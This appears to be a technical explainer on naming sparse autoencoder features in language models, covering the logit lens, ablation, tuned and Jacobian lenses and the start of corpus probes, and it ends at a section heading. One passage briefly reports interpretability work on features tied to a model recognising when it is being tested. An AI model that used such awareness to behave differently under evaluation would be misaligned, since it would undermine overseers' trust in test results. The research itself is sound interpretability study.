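# Naming sparse autoencoder features: logit lens, corpus probes, ablation and the validation of labels

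## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what its label claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, using a few active units from a large dictionary. Each unit in the dictionary is called a feature. Dictionaries range from a few hundred features to tens of millions, and the features have no names when training ends. A person or a language model then labels a feature with a short description, such as "legal language". The evidence for a label can be the output tokens the feature promotes, the text on which it activates, or the change in the model's output when a researcher removes or amplifies it. These kinds of evidence address different questions and don't always lead to the same label.

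### The residual stream, the unembedding and the logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the network's neurons, work on one position at a time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes the stream as the network's communication backbone because components in different layers affect one another through what they add to it.

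After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), the logit of a token $w$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x^{L} U_w$$

where $x^{L}$ is the final residual vector and $U_w$ is the column of the unembedding that belongs to $w$. The final vector is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers added. The logit is therefore a sum too, and one can work out roughly how much any single addition raised or lowered it. ("Roughly" because the model normalises the vector before the unembedding.) The logit lens applies the same multiplication to the vector of a single feature.

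### Why researchers do not simply label neurons

A neuron is the most obvious unit to name, but in language models no single name often covers everything a neuron responds to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

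The usual explanation is superposition. A network in superposition represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, and it represents each one as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when properties outnumber neurons, the pigeonhole principle rules out giving each property its own neuron. Sharing neurons works because the properties are sparse, meaning each occurs rarely. Few passages contain both Korean and HTTP requests, for example, so the directions for those two properties can overlap a little and seldom interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks, including one in which five properties had to share two dimensions while the experimenters varied how rarely each property occurred.

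Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron activates at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. In their example, there is a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron activates only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and gives the other three tokens equal probability the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it activates for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction equally between two tokens, which lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. After these experiments, the team stopped trying to build models with monosemantic neurons and turned to decomposing the activations of trained models.

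### The encoder column and the decoder row

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and computes

$$z = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = z W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ has one entry per feature, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. On any one token, nearly all entries of $z$ are zero. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 features for 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Its largest dictionary had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

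Feature $i$ has two vectors, column $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and row $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The SAE takes the dot product of the encoder column with $x$ and adds a bias, and the result determines whether and how strongly the feature activates. The SAE then multiplies the decoder row by the activation $z_i$ and adds the product to the reconstruction. In the field's shorthand, the encoder column "reads" and the decoder row "writes". "Writes" is slightly loose, because the model runs without the SAE. The model's own activation equals the sum of the active decoder rows, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a bias and the SAE's reconstruction error. Papers that put the matrix to the left of the vector, such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), have encoder rows and decoder columns, but the arithmetic is the same.

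A feature's encoder and decoder vectors need not point the same way. Bricken and colleagues found three features for different kinds of base64 strings, a format that stores data as letters and digits. The features had similar decoder vectors, but their encoder vectors were further apart, which helped to distinguish the three kinds of string. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the alignment across whole dictionaries, using the cosine similarity between each feature's encoder column and decoder row (1 means the same direction). In Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the similarity averaged about 0.8 on Gemma-2-9B, but was only about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope, the corresponding set for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth.

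The same feature can need one description for what it reads and another for what it writes. Liu and Deng compared each encoder column with the model's input embeddings and each decoder row with its unembedding, and counted how often the best-matching tokens formed a coherent group. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, encoder columns often produced such a group and decoder rows almost never did, so an early feature in this model may have an obvious name for what it reads but no token-level name for what it writes. By the last layer, more than half of the decoder rows produced a coherent group, while the share of encoder columns that did had fallen to almost nothing well before then. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs, but the pattern across depth held when Liu and Deng changed them.

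*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) argues that in an ordinary SAE only the decoder carries the representation. Training requires the encoder to produce signals from which the decoder can rebuild the input, but it does not require the encoder to be interpretable.

### What training rewards

The standard training loss, averaged over many activations, has two terms:

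$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two. Neither term refers to meaning or to the model's output. Templeton and colleagues call the objective "only a proxy" for interpretability and say they have no principled way to choose the trade-off between its terms.

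Roughly 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary did not activate once in a sample of ten million tokens, so the sample contained no examples from which to name them.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate properties that always occur together. For example, if every contract in the training text had numbered clauses, and nothing else did, a single feature could cover both, and the labels "legal language" and "numbered clauses" would fit its activations equally well.

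Bricken and colleagues worry that because an SAE learns from activations alone, its features could in principle reflect structure in the training text that has no bearing on how the model works. Researchers can check for this by testing how a feature affects the model's output. The SAE isn't trained on these effects, so a sensible one is separate evidence that the feature reflects how the model works.

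### Three claims in one label

Someone who labels a feature "legal language" may mean that it activates on contracts, statutes and court rulings, which is an input claim. They may instead be making an output claim, that the feature makes words such as "hereby" and "plaintiff" more probable when it is active. Or they may be describing its role in a computation, for example that the model uses it to connect a term in a contract with its definition.

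The input claim has two parts, specificity and sensitivity. If the label is "legal text", specificity means that the text is legal when the feature is active, and sensitivity means that the feature is active when the text is legal. Bricken and colleagues report a highly specific feature for Arabic script: Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature activated. The feature was not perfectly sensitive. In a random sample of passages, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature activated in exactly those places.

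Testing the output claim or the role claim requires intervening on the model. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to its average, and measures what changes. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, or fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value, while the model runs.

Three invented features show how the claims come apart. Someone could defend the label "legal language" for each of them, on different grounds.

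| Activates on | Tokens it favours | What ablation changes | Claim that holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts, statutes and rulings | Line breaks and closing brackets | Layout; the legal wording stays the same | Input |
| Sermons and formal speeches | "hereby", "pursuant", "plaintiff" | Almost nothing, because other features make these words very unlikely there | Output |
| Capitalised nouns in any kind of text | No recognisable group | In contracts, attention to the definitions drops and predictions get worse; other text hardly changes | Role |

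The second row is based on a possibility Bricken and colleagues list when discussing how a feature's weights could overstate its influence, though they checked their Arabic feature and found no sign of the problem. The last row has some support from Liu and Deng, who found features whose decoder rows strongly affect where the next layer's heads attend. They stress that such a feature need not correspond to any recognisable token. Ablating one of these features shifted attention from the position where it was active far more than ablating a comparable feature there, with a median ratio of at least 43 in every layer they tested. This supports a role in routing attention but doesn't show how to describe that role in human terms.

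Claims about a feature's role are also difficult because the role can change from one prompt to the next while the label stays the same. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then measured how much each feature contributed to the answer "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature was only the 97th most active across the prompt, and just three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. When they changed the sentence to one about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California feature mattered little. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that a strongly active feature need not contribute much to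 the answer.

*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) makes the same distinction for the units of transcoders, a related kind of network. It separates what a unit is positioned to read and write, which follows from its weights, from what the model actually used on a given input. Only the second is direct evidence for a role, and it comes one input at a time. Templeton and colleagues concede in their abstract that they lack rigorous methods for determining whether features in general capture the model's computations faithfully.

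### Automatic labels and the feature page

Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so language models write most labels. The model that writes a label is called the explainer, and it usually works from passages on which the feature activates. Another role, the judge, is to test the label, for example by rating how well other activating passages fit the description. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both roles. They used the automatic labels mainly to search the dictionary, and described them as a kind of helpful "variable name". Like a variable name, a good label helps people find what they are looking for, but a bad one doesn't change what the feature does.

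Readers are most likely to find such labels on Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature in many SAEs. Each page shows the label, which the site calls an explanation, and the explainer and method that produced it. It also shows which SAE the feature comes from, the tokens whose logits the feature raises and lowers most, and the activation density, the share of tokens on which the feature is active. A page can also list the passages that activate the feature most, and Liu and Deng took their ablation prompts from these lists.

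Feature 22894 in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B has little visible evidence for its label. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to notable actions, identities, or states of being", which is a very broad input claim. The tokens the feature promotes most are fragments such as "appa", "umbnails" and "resse", with logits of at most 0.15, and they don't suggest an output claim. The feature's density is 0.002%. If that figure comes from the 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens listed on the page, the feature activated on about sixty tokens out of three million. The page shows the notice "No Known Activations" instead of example passages, so readers have no text to check the label against.

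## Logit lens: which output tokens a feature favours

A transformer normally applies its unembedding only to the final residual vector. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens by also applying it to the residual vectors of GPT-2's earlier layers, and found that the resulting token distributions made intuitive sense. Each of these vectors mixes everything the model has computed up to that layer. To name an SAE feature, researchers apply the same operation to the feature's decoder row instead.

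For a feature $i$ with decoder row $d_i$, the score of token $w$ is

$$s_{i,w} = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\, U_w$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ is the normalisation the model applies just before the unembedding and $U_w$ is the unembedding column for $w$. This gives one score per vocabulary token. The researcher sorts the tokens by score, reads the ten or so at the top and at the bottom, and looks for something that each group has in common. If the top of the list contains "plaintiff", "defendant" and "appellate", then "promotes legal vocabulary" is a reasonable first label. The bottom of the list shows what the feature suppresses, and it is usually harder to read.

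The procedure, which some papers call VocabProj, scores every feature in a dictionary with one matrix multiplication, without using any text or running the model. The resulting label describes only the output tokens a feature favours, so it implies nothing about the text that activates the feature.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a three-dimensional residual stream, and one SAE feature has the decoder row $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Ignoring normalisation for now, the feature's score for the token "cold" is the dot product of this row with the token's unembedding column, $(0.9, -0.3, 0.1)$, which is $0.8 \times 0.9 + (-0.6) \times (-0.3) + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.90$. The same calculation gives the scores for the other tokens.

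| Token | Unembedding column | Score | Odds against "the" when the activation is 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold | (0.9, −0.3, 0.1) | 0.90 | about 90 times higher |
| ice | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | about 55 times higher |
| the | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | unchanged |
| fire | (−0.5, 0.7, 0.2) | −0.82 | about 60 times lower |

With "cold" and "ice" at the top and "fire" at the bottom, "cold things" is a plausible label.

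The last column follows from the softmax. The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens A and B is the exponential of the difference between their logits. A feature with activation $z$ adds $z\,s_{i,w}$ to the logit of $w$, so it multiplies that ratio by

$$e^{\,z\,(s_{i,A} - s_{i,B})}$$

The factor for "cold" against "the" is $e^{4.5}$, or about 90, at activation 5. It is about 2.5 at activation 1 and about 1.6 at activation 0.5.

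A feature's contribution to the logits therefore grows in proportion to its activation, while its effect on the odds grows exponentially. This may partly explain why strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones. At activation 5, this feature can determine almost by itself whether "cold" or "the" is more probable, whereas at 0.5 many other active features could outweigh it. Even a 90-fold increase in the odds doesn't always make a token likely. If "cold" started out a million times less probable than "the", it would still be more than ten thousand times less probable.

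Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 0.90 therefore means little without the other tokens' scores.

### What the normalisation changes

Before the unembedding, GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the residual vector and divides by the standard deviation. Llama and Gemma models divide by the root mean square instead. All of them then multiply each coordinate by a learned number, the gain.

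The gain can reorder a feature's token list, but the division can't, because it scales every score by the same factor. If the model in the example had a gain of 0.2 on the second coordinate and 1 on the others, the decoder row would become $(0.8, -0.12, 0)$. "Cold" would then score 0.76 and "ice" 0.80, so the two would swap places. Many researchers build the gain into the unembedding beforehand, which gives the same result, but leaving it out can give a different list.

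The division does affect the size of the scores. In a running model, the divisor depends on the whole residual vector at that position, and the feature contributes only part of that vector. If the divisor were 10, the feature at activation 5 would raise the logit of "cold" by 0.45 instead of 4.5, and the factor of 90 would shrink to 1.6. The divisor changes from token to token, so it can't be calculated from the decoder row.

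Liu and Deng normalise each decoder row on its own, which they acknowledge is an approximation. To check whether this changes the ranking of features, they compared normalised with unnormalised scores in Gemma-2-9B and found average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99 (1 means an identical order). This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because the check used attention scores, which they also compute from decoder rows, and compared normalisation with no normalisation. Comparing it with the divisors that arise in real text would have required running the model.

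### Reading the whole distribution

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a top-ten list leaves out nearly all of them. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, examined the full distribution of scores for features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For a typical feature, the distribution is roughly bell-shaped with a few high-scoring outliers, which are often related words. For example, the outliers of feature 6649 concern statistics, while its lowest-scoring tokens have no evident theme.

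They describe each distribution with its standard deviation $\sigma$ and two further statistics. With $\mu$ for the mean score and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, these are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_w \left(\frac{s_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_w \left(\frac{s_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right, where the favoured tokens are. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few tokens lie very far from the rest. The three statistics roughly separate four types of feature, which resemble types that earlier researchers found among GPT-2's neurons.

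| Type | Shape of the distribution | What the feature does to the tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local context | Low standard deviation, very high kurtosis | Promotes one token or a few, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, medium standard deviation | Promotes a larger set, such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Pushes a set of tokens down |
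| Partition | High standard deviation, low kurtosis, two humps in the clearest cases | Promotes about half the vocabulary and suppresses the rest, according to leading spaces and capital letters |

A top-ten list is particularly unhelpful for partition features. Feature 4467, for example, has no obvious theme on its Neuronpedia page. Bloom and Lin split its scores by whether the token starts with a space and found that it promotes tokens that don't. Ten tokens can't make that pattern clear, because it involves tens of thousands.

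The typology is informal. Bloom and Lin give no exact thresholds and don't report how many features belong to each type. They are unsure whether suppression and partition features are distinct, and they studied only one layer of one small model in detail.

### Testing a named set of tokens

Bloom and Lin also propose token set enrichment analysis, which tests a guess about what a feature promotes. They borrowed it from biology, where researchers test whether a set of genes clusters at one end of a ranked list. The user defines a set of tokens, such as all those written in capitals. The test goes down the feature's ranked list of tokens, raising a running total at each token in the set and lowering it at each token outside. If the set clusters near one end, the total moves far from zero, and the enrichment score measures how far.

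This test showed that the first label for feature 89 was too narrow. The top ten tokens were pairs of capital letters after a space, which suggested the label "two capital letters". But the enrichment score was high for the full set of 2,775 all-capitals tokens, and a plot of the scores showed that the feature promotes many of them, whatever their length. Its activations on Neuronpedia also fitted the broader reading.

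The enrichment score for feature 2896 was misleading. It was high for the 300 most common American boys' names and low for the corresponding girls' names, which suggests the label "boys' names". But common boys' names are not the tokens the feature promotes most. Titles such as "Mr" and rarer male names also score highly, and the ten lowest-scoring tokens have strongly female associations. The feature often activates on punctuation after "he" or "his". A label like "male rather than female" fits this evidence better, but Bloom and Lin had not tested a set of that kind. A high enrichment score shows only that a set's tokens tend towards one end of the list, and a set that describes the feature better may be missing from the library.

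The token sets can be faulty. Bloom and Lin collected verbs ending in "-ing" with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, which wrongly included "Viking", "Ring" and "String". Feature 5382, which had the highest enrichment score for this set, does not promote those three words, so the feature was more accurate than the set. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs, but the two sets overlap too much to show whether it promotes both. The method also has no significance threshold yet. Bloom and Lin calculated no p-values, and they plotted only the 5,000 most skewed features.

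### How many features have a readable token list

Liu and Deng measured readability across whole dictionaries. They call a feature "semantic" if its list passes three tests. They chose these tests from 23 candidates because the three overlap only moderately.

The first test is on spelling. For each pair among the top ten tokens, it counts the single-character edits that turn one into the other, divides by the length of the longer token and subtracts the result from 1. "Cold" and "Cold" with a small c score 0.75, while "cold" and "ice" score 0. The second test takes the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the same ten tokens, so it can recognise related words with different spellings. The third converts the 100 highest scores into probabilities with a softmax and computes their entropy,

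$$H = -\sum_{w \in \text{top }100} p_w \ln p_w$$

which is close to 0 when one token dominates and reaches its maximum, $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$, when all 100 are equal.

Feature 0 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B passes all three tests and resembles the invented example. Its top tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest". Feature 16382, in the same list of examples, also passes and promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh". These tokens are spelled alike, but it's hard to say what concept they express. Passing the tests therefore shows that a feature's token list is coherent, but not that the feature has a meaning.

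Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features pass in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs. None of the three measures has a natural gap between readable and unreadable lists, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the measure's median in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Half of that layer's features pass each test by construction. Relaxing the cut-offs to the lower quartile raised the share of Gemma features that passed to about 50%, and tightening them to the upper quartile lowered it to about 10%.

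The comparison between layers is more robust. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The ranking of layers by pass rate stayed almost the same across the range from lower to upper quartile, with rank correlations of at least 0.95.

Liu and Deng also had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, judge whether a feature's top five tokens share one meaning, without telling it which features had passed the tests. Its judgments largely agreed with the tests, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But they gave it only features that passed all three tests or failed all three, which excludes mixed cases, where disagreement seems most likely. A list of planets, for instance, might pass the test on embeddings but fail the one on spelling.

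### The matching lens for inputs

Liu and Deng's comparison of encoder columns with token embeddings uses the same arithmetic:

$$e_{i,w} = E_w \, W_{\text{enc}}^{(\cdot,i)}$$

where $E_w$ is the embedding of token $w$. A high score suggests that the token switches the feature on.

The input scores help explain the U-shape. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and in its SAEs a feature's encoder and decoder vectors mostly point in similar directions. An early feature that recognises the word "cold" in the prompt may therefore also seem to promote "cold" as the next word. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, and its early decoder rows are almost never readable. This suggests that many readable output lists in Gemma's first layers describe the input.

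Bloom and Lin met the same difficulty in GPT-2, which also shares one matrix between input and output. Their feature 18206 promotes girls' names, but it activates especially strongly on the second half of a girl's name that the tokeniser has split, such as the "ole" in "Carole". They could not tell how much the token list reflected a prediction and how much it reflected the name the model had just processed.

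The entropy test is weak on the input side, where the other two tests do most of the filtering. For Gemma-2-9B, Liu and Deng's cut-off is 4.60496 and the highest possible value is 4.60517, so a feature can pass with a nearly flat distribution over its top 100 tokens. This is probably because they don't normalise the encoder scores, and small unnormalised scores give almost equal probabilities after the softmax.

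### Does removing the feature affect the predicted tokens?

A token list is a prediction from the weights that ablation can test. Liu and Deng took up to 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they ran the model on the prompt that activates it most, cut off at the token where the activation peaks. They set the feature to zero and measured how much the logit of the feature's top-scoring token changed. As a control, they ablated a second feature that was active at the same position, had a decoder row of nearly the same length and failed all three coherence tests.

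The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with at most 0.13 for the controls. In Gemma-2-9B, the effect was smallest at layer 20, near the middle of the model, and largest at layer 40, close to the output. A change of 0.8 logits multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 logits by more than a thousand.

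This is good evidence that the lists of such features predict real effects, but the comparison favours these features in two ways. First, Liu and Deng measured both effects on the semantic feature's own top token, which there was no reason to expect the control to affect much. Second, they chose each prompt because the semantic feature is strongest there, and they matched the controls on the length of the decoder row but not on the activation that multiplies it. A weakly active control would have a small effect whatever its role. The semantic features also changed the whole next-token distribution more than the controls did, which addresses the first problem better than the second.

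The reported effects are absolute values, so they don't show whether ablating the feature lowered the top token's logit, as the label "promotes this token" implies, or raised it.

The test has no equivalent for the input scores, because setting a feature to zero removes its output but does not change which text activates it.

### What features without a readable list may be doing

Some features affect the model mainly by changing where it attends. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, and it attends most where query and key match. For every pair of features in one layer, Liu and Deng calculated how well the decoder row of one, as a query, matches the decoder row of the other, as a key, in each head $h$ of the next layer:

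$$a_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{q_i^{(h)} \cdot k_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $q_i^{(h)}$ and $k_j^{(h)}$ are the two normalised decoder rows after multiplication by the head's query and key matrices, and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of those vectors. A softmax over all possible keys turns the scores into simulated attention.

They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best-matching keys receive more than 95% of this attention. Query specialists make up on average 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B, 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head, it receives on average more than 25% of the attention from its ten strongest queries. Key hubs are much rarer, at 6% or less of features in every model. As with the token lists, these percentages depend on the chosen thresholds. The simulation also makes each feature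 compete with the whole dictionary, although a real position has at most a few hundred active features.

In the ablation tests, key hubs changed how much later positions attended to them far more than their controls did, with median ratios between 9 and 37. In the Gemma models, the features with the strongest links to attention mostly lacked readable token lists, and these links were strongest in the middle layers, where readable lists are least common. The two groups overlap a good deal, however, and in the early layers of Llama, features that recognise input tokens can have stronger links to attention than the others.

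The logit lens skips the layer through which an attention-routing feature acts, so an incoherent token list is not evidence that the feature is meaningless.

### Direct effects and the layers that follow

If an SAE sits at layer $\ell$, ablating feature $i$ changes the final residual vector by

$$\Delta x^{L} = -z_i d_i + \sum_{m > \ell} \Delta o_m$$

where $\Delta o_m$ is the change in what layer $m$ adds to the stream. Multiplying the first term by the unembedding gives the direct effect (up to normalisation), and this is the only part that the logit lens describes. The whole expression gives the total effect, which requires running the model. After the last layer the two coincide. In the middle of a model, the sum over later layers can reinforce the direct effect, cancel it or be much larger.

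A feature might mark the subject of a sentence as a country, and later layers may use it to retrieve the country's capital. The feature then contributes to the answer "Paris", even if "Paris" is not near the top of the feature's list of favoured tokens. Bloom and Lin warn that direct effects are only part of a feature's influence, and they leave open how to identify features that help to predict a later token instead of the next one.

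Some lists contain only scraps of text. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-3-1B for features related to whether a prompt looks like a test or ordinary use. For most of the features they examined, the logit lens returned digits and capital letters, fragments of Unicode characters from several languages, or, for feature 547, vocabulary entries that the model doesn't use. Only feature 15800 had an interpretable list, with "Statements", the Hindi for "assertion" and the Spanish "enunciado" at the top. The researchers treat the whole analysis as exploratory.

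Such lists are hard to interpret. Digits and capital letters could be a real output effect in a feature that responds to multiple-choice formats, which often continue with a number or a letter. Unused vocabulary entries can't be a useful prediction. They probably appear because training always lowers the probability of unused tokens, which pushes their unembedding vectors in much the same direction. A decoder row that points even slightly that way then brings the whole group to the top of the list. Feature 547 responded to the template text of question-and-answer prompts, such as the words that introduce the problem and the solution, but nothing in its token list would have suggested this.

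### Lenses that account for later layers

The plain logit lens treats the residual stream as though a direction meant the same in every layer. Several newer lenses insert a matrix $T_\ell$ that translates from layer $\ell$ to the last layer. Applied to a feature, they give

$$s_{i,w} = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i T_\ell)\, U_w$$

and when $T_\ell$ changes nothing, this is the logit lens again. A second feature in the invented model shows what difference the matrix can make. Its decoder row is $(0, 0, 1)$, so the logit lens puts "the" first with a score of 1. Suppose that later layers move whatever lies along the third coordinate to the first. The translated row is then $(1, 0, 0)$, "ice" scores 1, "cold" scores 0.9 and "the" scores 0. A label such as "promotes articles" would have been wrong.

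The best-known of these methods is the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They found that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable top tokens before layer 21. They attribute part of the problem to representational drift, in which the same content can take different forms in different layers. For each layer, the tuned lens learns a matrix and a constant vector that transform the activations so that the decoded predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. The constant can be ignored when decoding a single feature, because it is the same whether or not the feature is active.

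Belrose and colleagues tested models of up to 20 billion parameters and report that the tuned lens was more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens. But a lens can predict the final output well without showing what one feature does. If a feature tends to be active before the word "cold", the tuned lens's learned matrix may connect the two even when later layers ignore the feature. In Belrose and colleagues' causal experiments, the tuned lens relied on similar features to the model itself, so this is less of a concern in general, but it could still affect any particular label.

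The Jacobian lens reduces this risk by calculating the matrix from the model's own derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative tells how a small change to the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final vector at position $t'$, where $t'$ is $t$ or later. It is averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts. (With row vectors, as here, $T_\ell$ is the transpose of $J_\ell$.) Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up words that the model may produce further on, which the logit lens can do only by accident. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in intermediate layers,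 although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

Averaging can hide effects that would help name a feature. If a feature raises the logit of "Sacramento" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero. A derivative also describes the effect of small changes, so it may not predict what happens when a strongly active feature is ablated, which is a large change. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the results are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and that the basic method covers only concepts that a single token can express.

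At the other extreme, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a separate linear map for each prompt, with no averaging. Its "detached Jacobian" holds fixed the parts of the calculation that depend on the input, such as the attention weights, so that the model's prediction for that prompt becomes linear. The map can show how a particular prediction came about, but because it is specific to one prompt, it can't supply a single token list for a feature in general.

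All these methods were built for whole residual vectors. Replacing the vector with a decoder row is mathematically simple, but good results for whole vectors don't guarantee good labels for single features.

### How the fitting text affects the list

A lens fitted to text can also pick up properties of that text. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted Jacobian lenses on English and on Chinese text and applied them to identical residual vectors. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language gave different top tokens for at most 10%. When a Chinese prompt asked Qwen3.5-9B for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned the Chinese word for London.

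Gurnee and colleagues took English tokens from intermediate layers as evidence that the model was working in English on a Chinese prompt. The result from He and colleagues weakens that inference, because the language of the tokens can come from the lens. A label such as "English words for cities" would therefore need evidence from another method.

Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, looks for what such tokens have in common. It trains an SAE on the unembedding itself, so that each token's vector becomes a sum of shared parts:

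$$U_w = \mu + \sum_k c_{w,k}\, r_k + \varepsilon_w$$

where $\mu$ is the average token vector, the $r_k$ are directions called readout features, the $c_{w,k}$ are their weights for token $w$, and $\varepsilon_w$ is what remains. Multiplying a residual vector by each part shows how much each readout feature adds to the token's logit. For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B's logit for "bug" was 20.37 higher than its logit for "insect". The readout features accounted for 20.43 of this and the remainder for −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features connected with software defects. An ordinary token list shows "bug" without indicating which sense is involved.

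In the London example, the same readout feature contributed most to both answers. The same was true in 44% of the cases where the English and Chinese lenses disagreed in Qwen, and in about 60% of those in Ministral. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from using different words for the same content, but in many cases the lenses differ in more than word choice.

Across six models, the method reconstructed logit differences with the right sign and an error below half the true value in 72% to 81% of cases, at least 8.9 percentage points better than the strongest of six simpler methods. The quality of the reconstruction varies between models. When He and colleagues replaced the unembedding of Gemma-4-E2B with the reconstructed version, the top token stayed the same for only 33% of the vectors they tested. The readout features also change somewhat with the training seed.

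The same decomposition would work for an SAE feature's decoder row, although He and colleagues tested it on residual vectors. It could group "cold", "Cold" and the Spanish "frío" under one readout feature, which would make a long list easier to name. It would not correct errors in the list caused by the lens ignoring later layers, because it does not change the translation from layer to layer. The readout features also need names, and He and colleagues label them with the tokens that use them most.

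## Corpus probes: which text activates a feature

A corpus probe names a feature from the text that activates it, so the label is a claim about the feature's input. In an open probe, a person or an explainer model reads some of the activating passages and writes a free-form label. In a closed probe, a program compares the feature's activations with the categories in a corpus that people have labelled, and uses the best-matching category as the label.

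### From a corpus to a written label

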